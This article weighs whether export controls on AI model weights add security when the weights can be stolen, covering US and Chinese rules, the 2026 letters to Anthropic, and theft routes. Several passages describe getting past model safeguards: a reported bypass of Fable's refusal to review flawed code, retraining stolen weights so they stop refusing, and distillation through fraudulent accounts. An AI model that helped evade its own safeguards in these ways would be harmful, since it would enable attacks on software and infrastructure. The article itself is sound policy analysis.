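# Do export controls on AI model weights add security if weights can be stolen?

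## Model weights, the rules on exporting them, and the ways they can leak

An export control on AI model weights requires anyone to get a government licence before sending the trained parameters of an advanced AI model abroad or sharing them with a foreigner at home. The United States wrote the first such control in January 2025, never enforced it, and deleted it in November 2026. In between, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by letter. China published a draft control of its own in October 2026. Supporters and sceptics of these rules agree that weights are a computer file that a hacker or a disloyal employee can copy despite the rules, but they disagree about how much that matters.

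### What the file contains and what a thief can do with it

A large AI model consists of an architecture, which is the design of a very long calculation, and the numbers used in that calculation, called weights. The developer starts with random weights, runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and adjusts the weights slightly each time the output is wrong. The trained weights encode nearly everything the model can do, and they are stored in a file. A closed-weight developer keeps this file private and sells only the use of the model over the internet, while an open-weight developer publishes it for anyone to download.

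Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The figures are old, but a gap that large makes the weights worth stealing.

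RAND says a thief also needs the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is the smaller obstacle, because many engineers know it and could leak it from memory, and a specialist might infer it from the structure of the weights.

A country short of chips could put stolen weights to narrow uses straight away, but it would struggle to use them as widely as the company that built the model. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. Running the model requires loading the weights into the memory of specialised chips, and no single chip has room for them. Nvidia's H200, a chip from the 2023 generation, holds 141 gigabytes, so one working copy would need about thirty. A state could easily obtain that many. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies at once for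 research or hacking, takes large data centres.

A developer that sells access to a model can refuse requests, log them and cut off a customer, but someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. RAND judged abuse "without restrictions or monitoring" to be quite feasible once someone has the weights. The thief does not get the training data, the training code or the people who will build the next version, and the stolen weights lose value as newer models come out.

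### Six routes, and the ones a licence reaches

An export licensing law covers only what counts as an export. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, defines exports in the Export Administration Regulations. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), says BIS has long held that a company exports when it ships hardware or transfers software code out of the country, or makes software available for download abroad. Moving an item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and transferring it to a new user within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

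Set against those definitions, the ways in which a rival might gain a model's abilities look like this:

| Route | What happens | Does a licence requirement reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful transfer | The holder sends the file abroad, installs it in a foreign data centre, shows it to foreign staff or sells the company that owns it | Yes |
| Hacking | An outsider breaks into the holder's systems and copies the file | No |
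| Insiders | Someone with legitimate access takes a copy | Only by screening foreign staff before they get access |
| Physical access to a hosting site | Someone with hands on the servers removes or taps them | Not the act itself, but a licence can decide whether a copy sits there at all |
| Distillation and other remote use | A customer uses the model over the internet, perhaps to train a second model on its answers | Traditionally no; the US letters of June 2026 claimed yes |
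| Open release | The developer publishes the weights | No, under both the US rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft |

A hacker who copies weights to a server in another country may well break export law in addition to computer-crime law. That gives prosecutors another charge if they can reach the defendant. But a licence requirement works by making people seek permission before they export, so it doesn't stop hackers, who don't apply for licences.

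Export controls have a less clear-cut effect on leaks through insiders and hosting sites. A deemed-export rule requires an American laboratory to get permission before a foreign engineer can read controlled weights, which reduces the number of people who could steal them. The rule doesn't stop a citizen from stealing them for money. The government can also refuse to let a copy go to hosting sites (data centres that keep a usable copy of the weights to serve nearby users) in a given country. Once it has allowed the export, it can control what staff there do only through any security conditions it attached to the permission.

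Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to imitate them. The developer needs an account but doesn't have to break in. Wiley Rein notes that BIS had for years taken the view that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners remotely use software running on a US server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. On that view, an ordinary export control on weights does not restrict distillation.

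Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. RAND left published models out of its study for the same reason, since there is no value in guarding one copy of something that anyone can download.

"Weights can be stolen" is an incomplete claim until someone says by whom. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and matched them with five security levels, each of which describes the protection that should stop one more class:

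- **SL1** should stop amateurs.
- **SL2** should stop professional hackers who make an opportunistic attempt with modest effort.
- **SL3** should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4** should stop the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations.
- **SL5** should stop the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

A laboratory at SL3 can therefore expect to hold off an organised criminal gang, but not a foreign intelligence service that has made the theft a priority. The scale rests more on judgement than on tests. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists, and its scores for what each class of attacker can do are rounded averages of their opinions. RAND says they sometimes disagreed significantly. It also describes the classes of attacker as points along a continuum,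 so the difference between a strong SL3 and a weak SL4 means little.

The size of a weight file makes it easier to protect, because several terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a page of source code. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the whole file, so a developer can put it behind interfaces that resist copying. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold it.

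### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the first control on weights in the last days of the Biden administration. It dealt at length with chips and also created a new entry for weights on the US control list, ECCN 4E091.

The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It excluded open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, on the reasoning that there is no point in restricting a model when a better one is free. Under the second exclusion, each time a developer anywhere released an open model stronger than the previous best, the limit below which American companies could export closed models freely would have risen.

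Exporters needed a licence to send weights above the threshold to any country in the world. The National Law Review (July 2026) describes a presumption of denial outside a short list of allies, meaning that an applicant should expect a refusal unless it could show why its case was different. A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization exempted companies with headquarters in the United States and the listed allied countries. The rule would have let American and allied firms move weights among themselves but stopped them from transferring weights to nearly anyone else.

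The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States. Section 734.9(l) of the regulations, a foreign direct product rule, applied US law to models trained in facilities built around US-origin AI chips. Since American companies design most advanced AI chips, a laboratory in Paris or Abu Dhabi could have needed the US government's permission to export its own model.

BIS gave two kinds of reason for the framework. The first was the harm that advanced models could do in the wrong hands. BIS cited intelligence assessments that they might help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support offensive hacking and assist mass surveillance. The second was about where the technology would end up. BIS wanted "secure ecosystems" for spreading AI, and it let data-centre operators seek advance approval as validated end users. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial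 Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists cybersecurity, supply-chain and personnel security among the requirements for these operators. The framework therefore aimed from the start to do more than prevent lawful sales of weights to adversaries.

The rule became effective on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. No company ever had to obtain a licence under 4E091, so there is no record of how the control would have worked.

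The announcement was a press release, which does not amend a regulation, so the text of 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The National Law Review observed that a future official could have revived it without notice or public comment. Commerce sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

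The control on model weights formally ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, that took effect immediately. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) both confirm that the rule removed ECCN 4E091, and Holland & Knight adds that it also removed the control's coverage of weights made abroad. The entry had been in the regulations for 22 months.

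The new rule replaces the old rule's controls on chips but not its controls on weights. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres outside the United States that rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and tightens the conditions for chip factories. The announcement by BIS (2026) covers chips and servers but does not mention weights. At the start of December 2026, therefore, BIS had not replaced the entry for model weights that it deleted from the US control list. The agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

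The rules on chips still include limited controls on weights. A January 2026 regulation that allows case-by-case sales of H200-class chips to China requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer weights trained on them. Holland & Knight explains that the November rule also requires a chip supplier to ask whether a data centre's customers are training models for Chinese companies or providing models to them.

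Unlike 4E091, the chip rules can make stolen weights harder to use, because a thief needs chips to run the model. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that the new threshold corresponds to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That many H200s have roughly 107 terabytes of memory, enough to hold about 25 copies of a 4-terabyte model, not counting the memory needed for the computation. A second control applies when a Chinese company is the main user of a data centre. The new rule's text doesn't cover computing power rented inside the United States, since nobody has exported those chips. The rule would hamper a Chinese company that wanted to serve a stolen model to the world from rented foreign chips, but it would still leave a small team with a specific purpose plenty of computing power.

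### The letters to Anthropic

While 4E091 was not being enforced, the Commerce Department turned to the is-informed letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The department can send one without publishing a rule or holding a consultation. BIS had used one in April 2025 to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and the only public record of it was Nvidia's filing for investors.

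On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it switched the models off for all users worldwide.

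A second letter, dated 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Access to Fable resumed on 1 July, nineteen days after the first letter, with additional safeguards. Later that month, the National Law Review reported that Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

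According to press accounts that Mayer Brown cites, the trigger was a warning from another US company, which told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The bypass opened up the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding software flaws unknown to the software's makers and writing code to exploit them. The government was worried about what a user could make the models do over an ordinary connection, without obtaining the weights. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the letters changed how Anthropic stored or guarded the weights.

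The letter rested on two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to impose a requirement that covers every foreigner.

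Commerce also took two new steps. First, it treated a model itself as controlled technology, where the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not specify that item in its letter. Second, it treated access to a model over the internet as an export. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support the opposite view, and companies across the cloud industry had relied on them. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises the same doubt about the November chip rule and notes that the bill has not become law. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada,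 has sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that it exceeds the government's powers.

The letters covered a route that export law had left open. If Commerce's reading had stood as a general rule, a licence requirement would have covered distillation by foreign customers along with every other foreign use. The disruption was severe, because Anthropic had to turn away Americans too in order to keep foreigners out for a few weeks. A court might also reject Commerce's reading. The episode is weak evidence either way about what a control on weights can do, since it concerned the use of a service.

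### China's draft of October 2026

China's leading AI developers mostly publish their weights, and until October 2026 the government had let them. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports.

One of the AI entries would require a licence to export the core technology of large models. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it covers a model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export. Besides the weights, core technology includes key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for speeding up training and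 use, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's analysis. Separate entries would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as core data and require a licence to export those trained on "important data", even if the data never leave the country.

The first threshold, 10²⁶ operations, matches the American figure. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no released Chinese model whose estimated training run exceeded it as of 20 October; the largest was about a fifth of that. The size test would cover four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The top-ten test is vague and could cover many more models, since the draft names no ranking body and counts usage and training efficiency as well as performance.

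The draft distinguishes export from use in almost the opposite way from the letters to Anthropic. Under the draft, a foreigner can use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without that counting as an export. Installing the same model on servers abroad does count, although The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a Chinese provider using its own overseas infrastructure could qualify for automatic approval. The control doesn't cover weights that a developer has already published, and future open releases might also get automatic approval. China would thus require a license to move the weights abroad but not to offer the service, which is how most export lawyers thought American law worked before June 2026.

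The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI "under human control". ChinaTalk interprets the entries on large models as mainly protecting intellectual property. It links one part of the announcement to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the deal was undone after a Chinese security review. Under the draft, a purchase of that kind would need an export licence, because a foreign buyer gets the company's technology with the owner's full consent.

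The catalogue was still a draft in the latest accounts. Comments closed on 15 November, Jincheng Tongda & Neal described it on 17 November as still at the consultation stage, and Akin called it a proposal on 20 November. Since 16 October, however, exporters have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer ownership of any listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. Through registration the government can learn where weights are going, but the requirement does not yet stop them from leaving.

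### What the control could add

The American entry and the Chinese draft both work on lawful transfer, and a little arithmetic shows what such a control can add. Suppose that within some period, say a year, a rival has a chance L of getting a given model's weights with the holder's consent and a separate chance T of stealing them. Without a control, the chance that it gets them one way or the other is L + T − LT. Now let a control shut the lawful route completely, and call the chance of theft under the control T′. The rival's chance falls by

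L(1 − T) + (T − T′).

The first term is what the control adds by closing the lawful route, and it shrinks as theft gets easier. If L is 40 per cent, the term is 28 percentage points when T is 30 per cent, but only 4 when T is 90 per cent. The term is also small whenever L is small, and L may well be small without any law, because a company that has spent heavily on a closed model has its own reasons not to give a competitor the weights.

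The second term is the control's effect on theft. It is positive if licensing reduces theft by keeping copies out of poorly guarded places or making holders guard them better, and negative if a rival that can no longer buy the weights puts more effort into stealing them. The length of the period also matters, because a control that cannot prevent a theft might still delay it until the weights are no longer worth having.

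The sum leaves out distillation and open release, which can give a rival much of a model's ability whatever happens to the original file. Within those limits, it makes precise the question of what a control on lawful transfer adds when theft remains possible. If developers would seldom hand over closed weights even without the control, the answer depends almost entirely on whether T′ is smaller than T.

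## The case that controls add little while theft is possible

Sceptics of export controls on weights disagree about much else. Some regard the weights of the most advanced models as a national secret, and complain that governments focus on exports while laboratories fail to secure the weights. Others think it is a mistake to try to keep AI from rival countries at all. Most were writing about other controls, either the limits on chip sales or the June 2026 letters that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so their arguments apply only partly to a licence for weights.

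### Who the sceptics are

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for the security-first view in *Lock Down the Labs*, a June 2024 chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that American investment in AI will matter little if China can copy the weights or the research behind them. He cited an unnamed security expert's estimate that, even after an all-out private effort to improve security, China could probably steal the weights of a human-level system if that were its top priority. According to the expert, reducing the chance of theft below 10% would require something like a government project.

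Aschenbrenner, writing seven months before the first export control on weights, called the American controls on chips prescient but complained that the laboratories were leaking about as much as the controls withheld. He guessed that the controls had perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories, and that leaked research methods gave them a threefold gain that offset this.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold comes closer to attacking controls. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) rejects an approach popular in Washington, which lets companies set their own security and relies on export controls to slow China down. He objects that it leaves commercial firms to fend off a foreign intelligence service alone, and he would put the riskiest models in government-audited data centres run by vetted staff. A similar opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's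 *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, credits the chip controls with helping to sustain the American lead. These writers accept controls but consider security more urgent.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, reject denial altogether. They argue that three years of tightening chip controls pushed China to build cheaper, open models, and that the gap between the two countries narrowed anyway. They would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They concede that a hostile user of a Mythos-class model whose safeguards had failed could gain a real advantage over fragile financial and infrastructure systems. They criticize the chip controls and the June letters but do not discuss theft of weights. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*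 (2026), which mainly opposes limits on American open-weight releases, is milder. It accepts that export controls may buy time but denies that they can still decide which country leads.

Security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made a narrower request in an open letter in June 2026. They objected to losing a tool and asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the order on Fable and Mythos. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatures two days after the order.

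### A thief applies for no licence

Hackers do not apply for licences, so the delay and expense of a licensing rule fall on companies that meant to obey the law anyway. One comment in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block fable access* (2026) makes this complaint: "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026), the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, expected the order on Fable and Mythos to harm defenders and do "nothing to impede attackers". She expected the same kind of harm that followed in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on arms and dual-use exports, adopted a control on "intrusion software". Its wording was so broad that it covered people who report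 software flaws and respond to break-ins, and Moussouris spent years on the American expert group that negotiated exemptions for them.

Sceptics also cite the American controls on encryption in the 1990s. Before the AI Diffusion Rule appeared, Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, noted that the Clinton administration loosened these controls in 1996, after they had left innocent users abroad less secure and hurt American companies while showing little sign of achieving their purpose. He also asked how a government that struggles to stop physical goods from reaching Russia could control the movement of data.

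The encryption precedent fits open-weight models better than closed ones. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, so a competent programmer in another country could write a working version without stealing anything. Nobody can reproduce the weights of a closed model from a published description. A rival has to train its own model or obtain the file, and guarding the file is at least possible when few people have it.

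The direct reply to this objection is that a licence requirement applies to the lawful holder of the weights, whose security measures strongly affect how easy they are to steal. A rule that pharmacies must lock up their opioids can prevent burglaries in the same way. A government can allow a company to send weights abroad only if the recipient protects them in specified ways. The AI Diffusion Rule partly did this through its security requirements for validated end users.

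That reply applies only to controls that include such conditions, not to a bare ban or a letter about customer access. The United States has now dropped the conditions too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the November rule ended the validated end-user programme for data centres. Export conditions also protect only the copies that somebody wants to export.

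### Most copies never leave the country

Export law applies to weights when they cross a border or reach a foreigner, so it doesn't cover many of the copies that American developers keep in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. If most of the American share is in the United States, most working copies of American models are there too.

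Aschenbrenner predicted that, on current trends, China would get its AI breakthroughs by taking them from laboratories in San Francisco and London. In 2024, he wrote, thousands of people had access to the most important research secrets, with almost no background checks, and companies kept material on cloud services that were easy to hack. He also worried that the clusters used to run models would get weaker protection than those used to train them, although both hold the weights. Requiring a licence for exports fixes none of these weaknesses. Arnold cites a warning from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that examined the laboratories in 2025, that Chinese-made parts in the hardware supply chain could give Chinese intelligence a way in.

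Inside the country, export law operates through the rule on deemed exports, which covers releases to foreign staff. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule waived the licence for some of these releases, and that ECCN 4E091 did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code. A spy who stole the training methods but not the weights might therefore have taken nothing that 4E091 controlled.

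Aschenbrenner draws no conclusion against export controls from this, but a sceptic could easily conclude that they govern the smaller part of the problem. How much smaller is uncertain, because a thief looks for the worst-guarded copy, so a single foreign site could matter more than its share of the copies suggests.

### One copy is enough

A country has to smuggle in every advanced chip it wants, but it needs to obtain a model's weights only once because it can then copy the file freely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that export controls have worked reasonably well for physical goods, because officials can trace them, and less well for software, because anyone can copy it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, counts protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. If such an attacker can probably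 steal the weights anyway, using export controls to block another route to them seems hardly worth the effort.

The sum at the end of the previous section shows how far this is true. If T is again the chance of theft and L the chance of a lawful transfer, completely closing the lawful route cuts the rival's total chance of getting the weights from 1 − (1 − T)(1 − L) to T, a reduction of L(1 − T). The table sets L at 0.3. All its numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured L or T for any real model.

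| Chance of theft (T) | Rival's chance without the control | With the control | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The control removes 6 points from a risk of 86 when theft is likely, but more than half of the risk when theft is unlikely.

The formula also supports the people who want security first. In the top row, if better security lowers T from 0.8 to 0.6 with no export control, the rival's chance drops from 0.86 to 0.72. That drop of 0.14 is more than twice what the control achieves alone. Better security also makes the control more useful, since closing the lawful route now lowers the rival's chance by 0.12 instead of 0.06. Doing both lowers it by 0.26, more than the two separate reductions added together. The argument that one copy is enough is therefore a reason to fix security early, but not a reason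 to give up on controls afterwards. A government that expects its laboratories to become much more secure has a reason to want a control in place by then.

The most important of several assumptions behind these numbers is that the control does not change T. If licence conditions reduced T from 0.8 to 0.7, the total saving would be 0.16 instead of 0.06, and most of it would come from a reduction in theft, which the control supposedly cannot affect. If a rival that lost access to lawful copies tried harder to steal the weights and T rose to 0.86, the saving would be zero.

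The formula also treats the two routes as independent, which they may not be. A state that is good at hacking is probably good at setting up front companies too. A control that closed the lawful route completely would reduce the rival's chance of getting the weights by the probability that the lawful route would have worked and theft would have failed. With L at 0.3 and T at 0.8, that reduction could be anywhere from zero, if the lawful route works only when theft would have worked too, to 0.2, if it works whenever theft fails. The control probably won't close the lawful route completely, because some licence holders will break their promises. If it closed only half of the route, the reduction would be half as large.

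The sceptics' own figures for T concern a top-priority operation by China, and the estimate that Aschenbrenner relays is one person's judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. T is surely lower for a criminal gang than for a major intelligence service. But a gang is also unlikely to get a lawful copy, so the control may add little there too.

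A rival can also catch up without stealing the weights or receiving them lawfully. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises Congress on China that Beijing may want to steal algorithms, practical know-how about training and chips, as well as weights. Just Security describes distillation campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from frontier models. It cautions that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability such a campaign transfers. If a third independent route gave the rival the same thing with probability D, the control's saving would shrink to L(1 − T)(1 − D), so a D of one half would halve every figure in the last column.

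Distillation and open models, however, do not give a rival quite what stolen weights would. The signatories of the June letter said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese open model Kimi 2.7 could also do what had alarmed the government about Fable. But in July, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer and stronger Chinese model, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. In a simulated break-in of 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the break-in once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times. When asked to exploit 41 recent flaws in a browser component, K3 never achieved the most serious result, which the best closed models achieved about twenty times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so a thief with the weights would see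 this full difference, but an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller one.

The letter may still be right about Fable. Stamos told Axios that the capability at issue was writing a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a software flaw is real, and that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. But if he is right, the Mythos weights are worth stealing or buying even if there are other ways to get a weaker model.

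### What the controls cost

A control that reduces the risk only slightly can still be worthwhile if it does little harm itself. Suppose that a rival getting the weights would do 100 units of harm. On the illustrative figures above, closing the lawful route prevents an expected 6 units of harm when theft is likely and 24 when it is unlikely, so a control that does more harm than that leaves us worse off. The sceptics say that controls do a lot of harm, and most of their evidence comes from the nineteen days in June when nobody could use Fable.

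Security teams lost their best tool. Moussouris had privately read the research that set off the order, and Luta Security gives her account of it. She says the researchers gave Anthropic's models code with known or planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, so they asked the models to fix it, then turned the output by hand into scripts that test whether the repairs work. According to Moussouris, defenders do this every day, and a developer cannot remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She believed she was the only outside expert who had seen the paper, so her description had not been independently checked when she published it.

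Some of the damage continued after the order ended. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* (2026) reports that Fable returned with stricter guardrails, which Anthropic admits flag more harmless requests during routine coding, and that flagged work goes to an older model. Moussouris expects other American developers to add similar guardrails to avoid such an order themselves. Meanwhile, she says, Chinese developers who had been distilling Fable and Mythos switched to distilling GPT-5.5.

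Graylin and Rosenwasser's main objection is the loss of talent. They cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals shuts most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own best models. This is an overstatement, because American export law does not generally count citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, wherever they were born, so the share of staff affected must be smaller than the foreign-born share. It may still be large enough to delay a project, and the ban may also deter researchers who don't realise they are exempt.

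Allies reacted badly to the episode. National Law Review reports that President Macron warned at the G7 summit that month of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that competitors responded immediately: the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day, and a Japanese laboratory advertised frontier capability free of export-control risk. Large models take much longer than a day to train, so these launches show how companies used the order in their marketing but are little evidence of what it caused. The same article reports that Chinese models account for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on the routing platform OpenRouter, but their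 share began rising in late 2024.

Complaints about the earlier AI Diffusion Rule mostly concerned chips. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* (2025) quotes an Nvidia vice president as saying the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", but he objected because it covered hardware already found in gaming computers. According to Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), when the Commerce Department dropped the rule, it complained of burdens on industry and of partner countries relegated to "second-tier" status. The rule's entry for weights can't have added much to those burdens at first, because BIS believed that no existing model met the entry's criteria.

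Supporters of controls can therefore reply that most of the harm comes from how particular controls are designed. A licence requirement only for moving the weight file would have let foreign customers and American defenders keep using Fable. The government can also exempt a laboratory's foreign staff, as it did for some of them in the AI Diffusion Rule and for Anthropic's employees working on Mythos in the second June letter. Hoefer (2025) makes a similar argument in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*. He warns that sweeping restrictions could drive research abroad and leave the government knowing less about where models go, but he thought the AI Diffusion Rule struck a careful balance.

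A narrow control on weights would still reduce allies' trust somewhat. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to seek control over where and how the models they depend on run. For an American closed model, that can mean keeping a copy of the weights within their borders, which 4E091 would have barred for most of the world.

It is less clear whether export controls also distract from security work. Arnold thinks they help politicians feel that the problem is being handled, but he offers no evidence that a laboratory or an agency did less about security because a control existed. Aschenbrenner wanted both export controls and security work. The order of events gives Arnold's complaint some support. The government issued a licensing rule for weights in January 2025, and that August Arnold was still urging Congress to pass a bill that would have the National Security Agency write a playbook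 for protecting weights.

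## The case that controls make theft harder

The strongest argument for export controls on weights is that they let the government require better security in return for permission to export. Developers and cloud companies want copies of the weights near their foreign customers, so they have a reason to accept such terms. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, let American and allied companies send controlled weights abroad without applying for a licence if they kept them in a data centre that met a list of security requirements. Better security makes theft harder, so the control lowers T, the chance of theft in the earlier calculation, as well as closing off lawful transfers.

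The Biden administration defended the rule partly on this ground. In a January 2025 fact sheet, the White House listed the security standards for weights separately from the limits on transfers to "non-trusted actors". It said the standards would let companies store and use weights around the world "while helping prevent illicit adversary access", which includes theft. BIS wrote that advanced models could bring large economic and social benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists cyber theft of weights among the gaps that the rule tried to close.

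### How permission to export pays for security

The government can offer permission to export weights only if it refuses by default. BIS set that default by requiring a licence worldwide and presuming denial for companies headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed allies and partners.

The exception let a company from a listed country receive the weights without a licence, anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, if it kept them in a facility that followed three paragraphs of an annex on data-centre security. An American cloud company could therefore host a controlled model in a suitably protected building in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not use the exception, however well it guarded its servers, because Brazil was not a listed country.

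A company then has to decide whether access is worth the expense. Suppose that the right to host weights abroad earns it V a year and that the required security costs C a year. If it only pretends to comply, it saves C but runs a chance d of losing its approval, and V with it. A company that cares only about money will comply if

d × V > C.

If, to use invented figures, the export permission is worth $500 million (V) and the required security costs $50 million (C), the company complies only when its chance of getting caught breaking the rules is above 10 per cent. Fines and a damaged reputation would lower that threshold somewhat. But even a valuable permission adds little security if nobody inspects the company's security measures.

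The rule was designed to keep the chance of getting caught high, at least for validated end users, the data-centre operators with advance approval. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, the annex on data-centre security, required these operators to report their own failures, keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS's audits of their records and buildings. BIS could withdraw an operator's status in one country or worldwide and refuse it further chips. Approval was also easier to lose than to get. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, and other agencies where appropriate, had to approve an operator unanimously but could remove one by majority vote.

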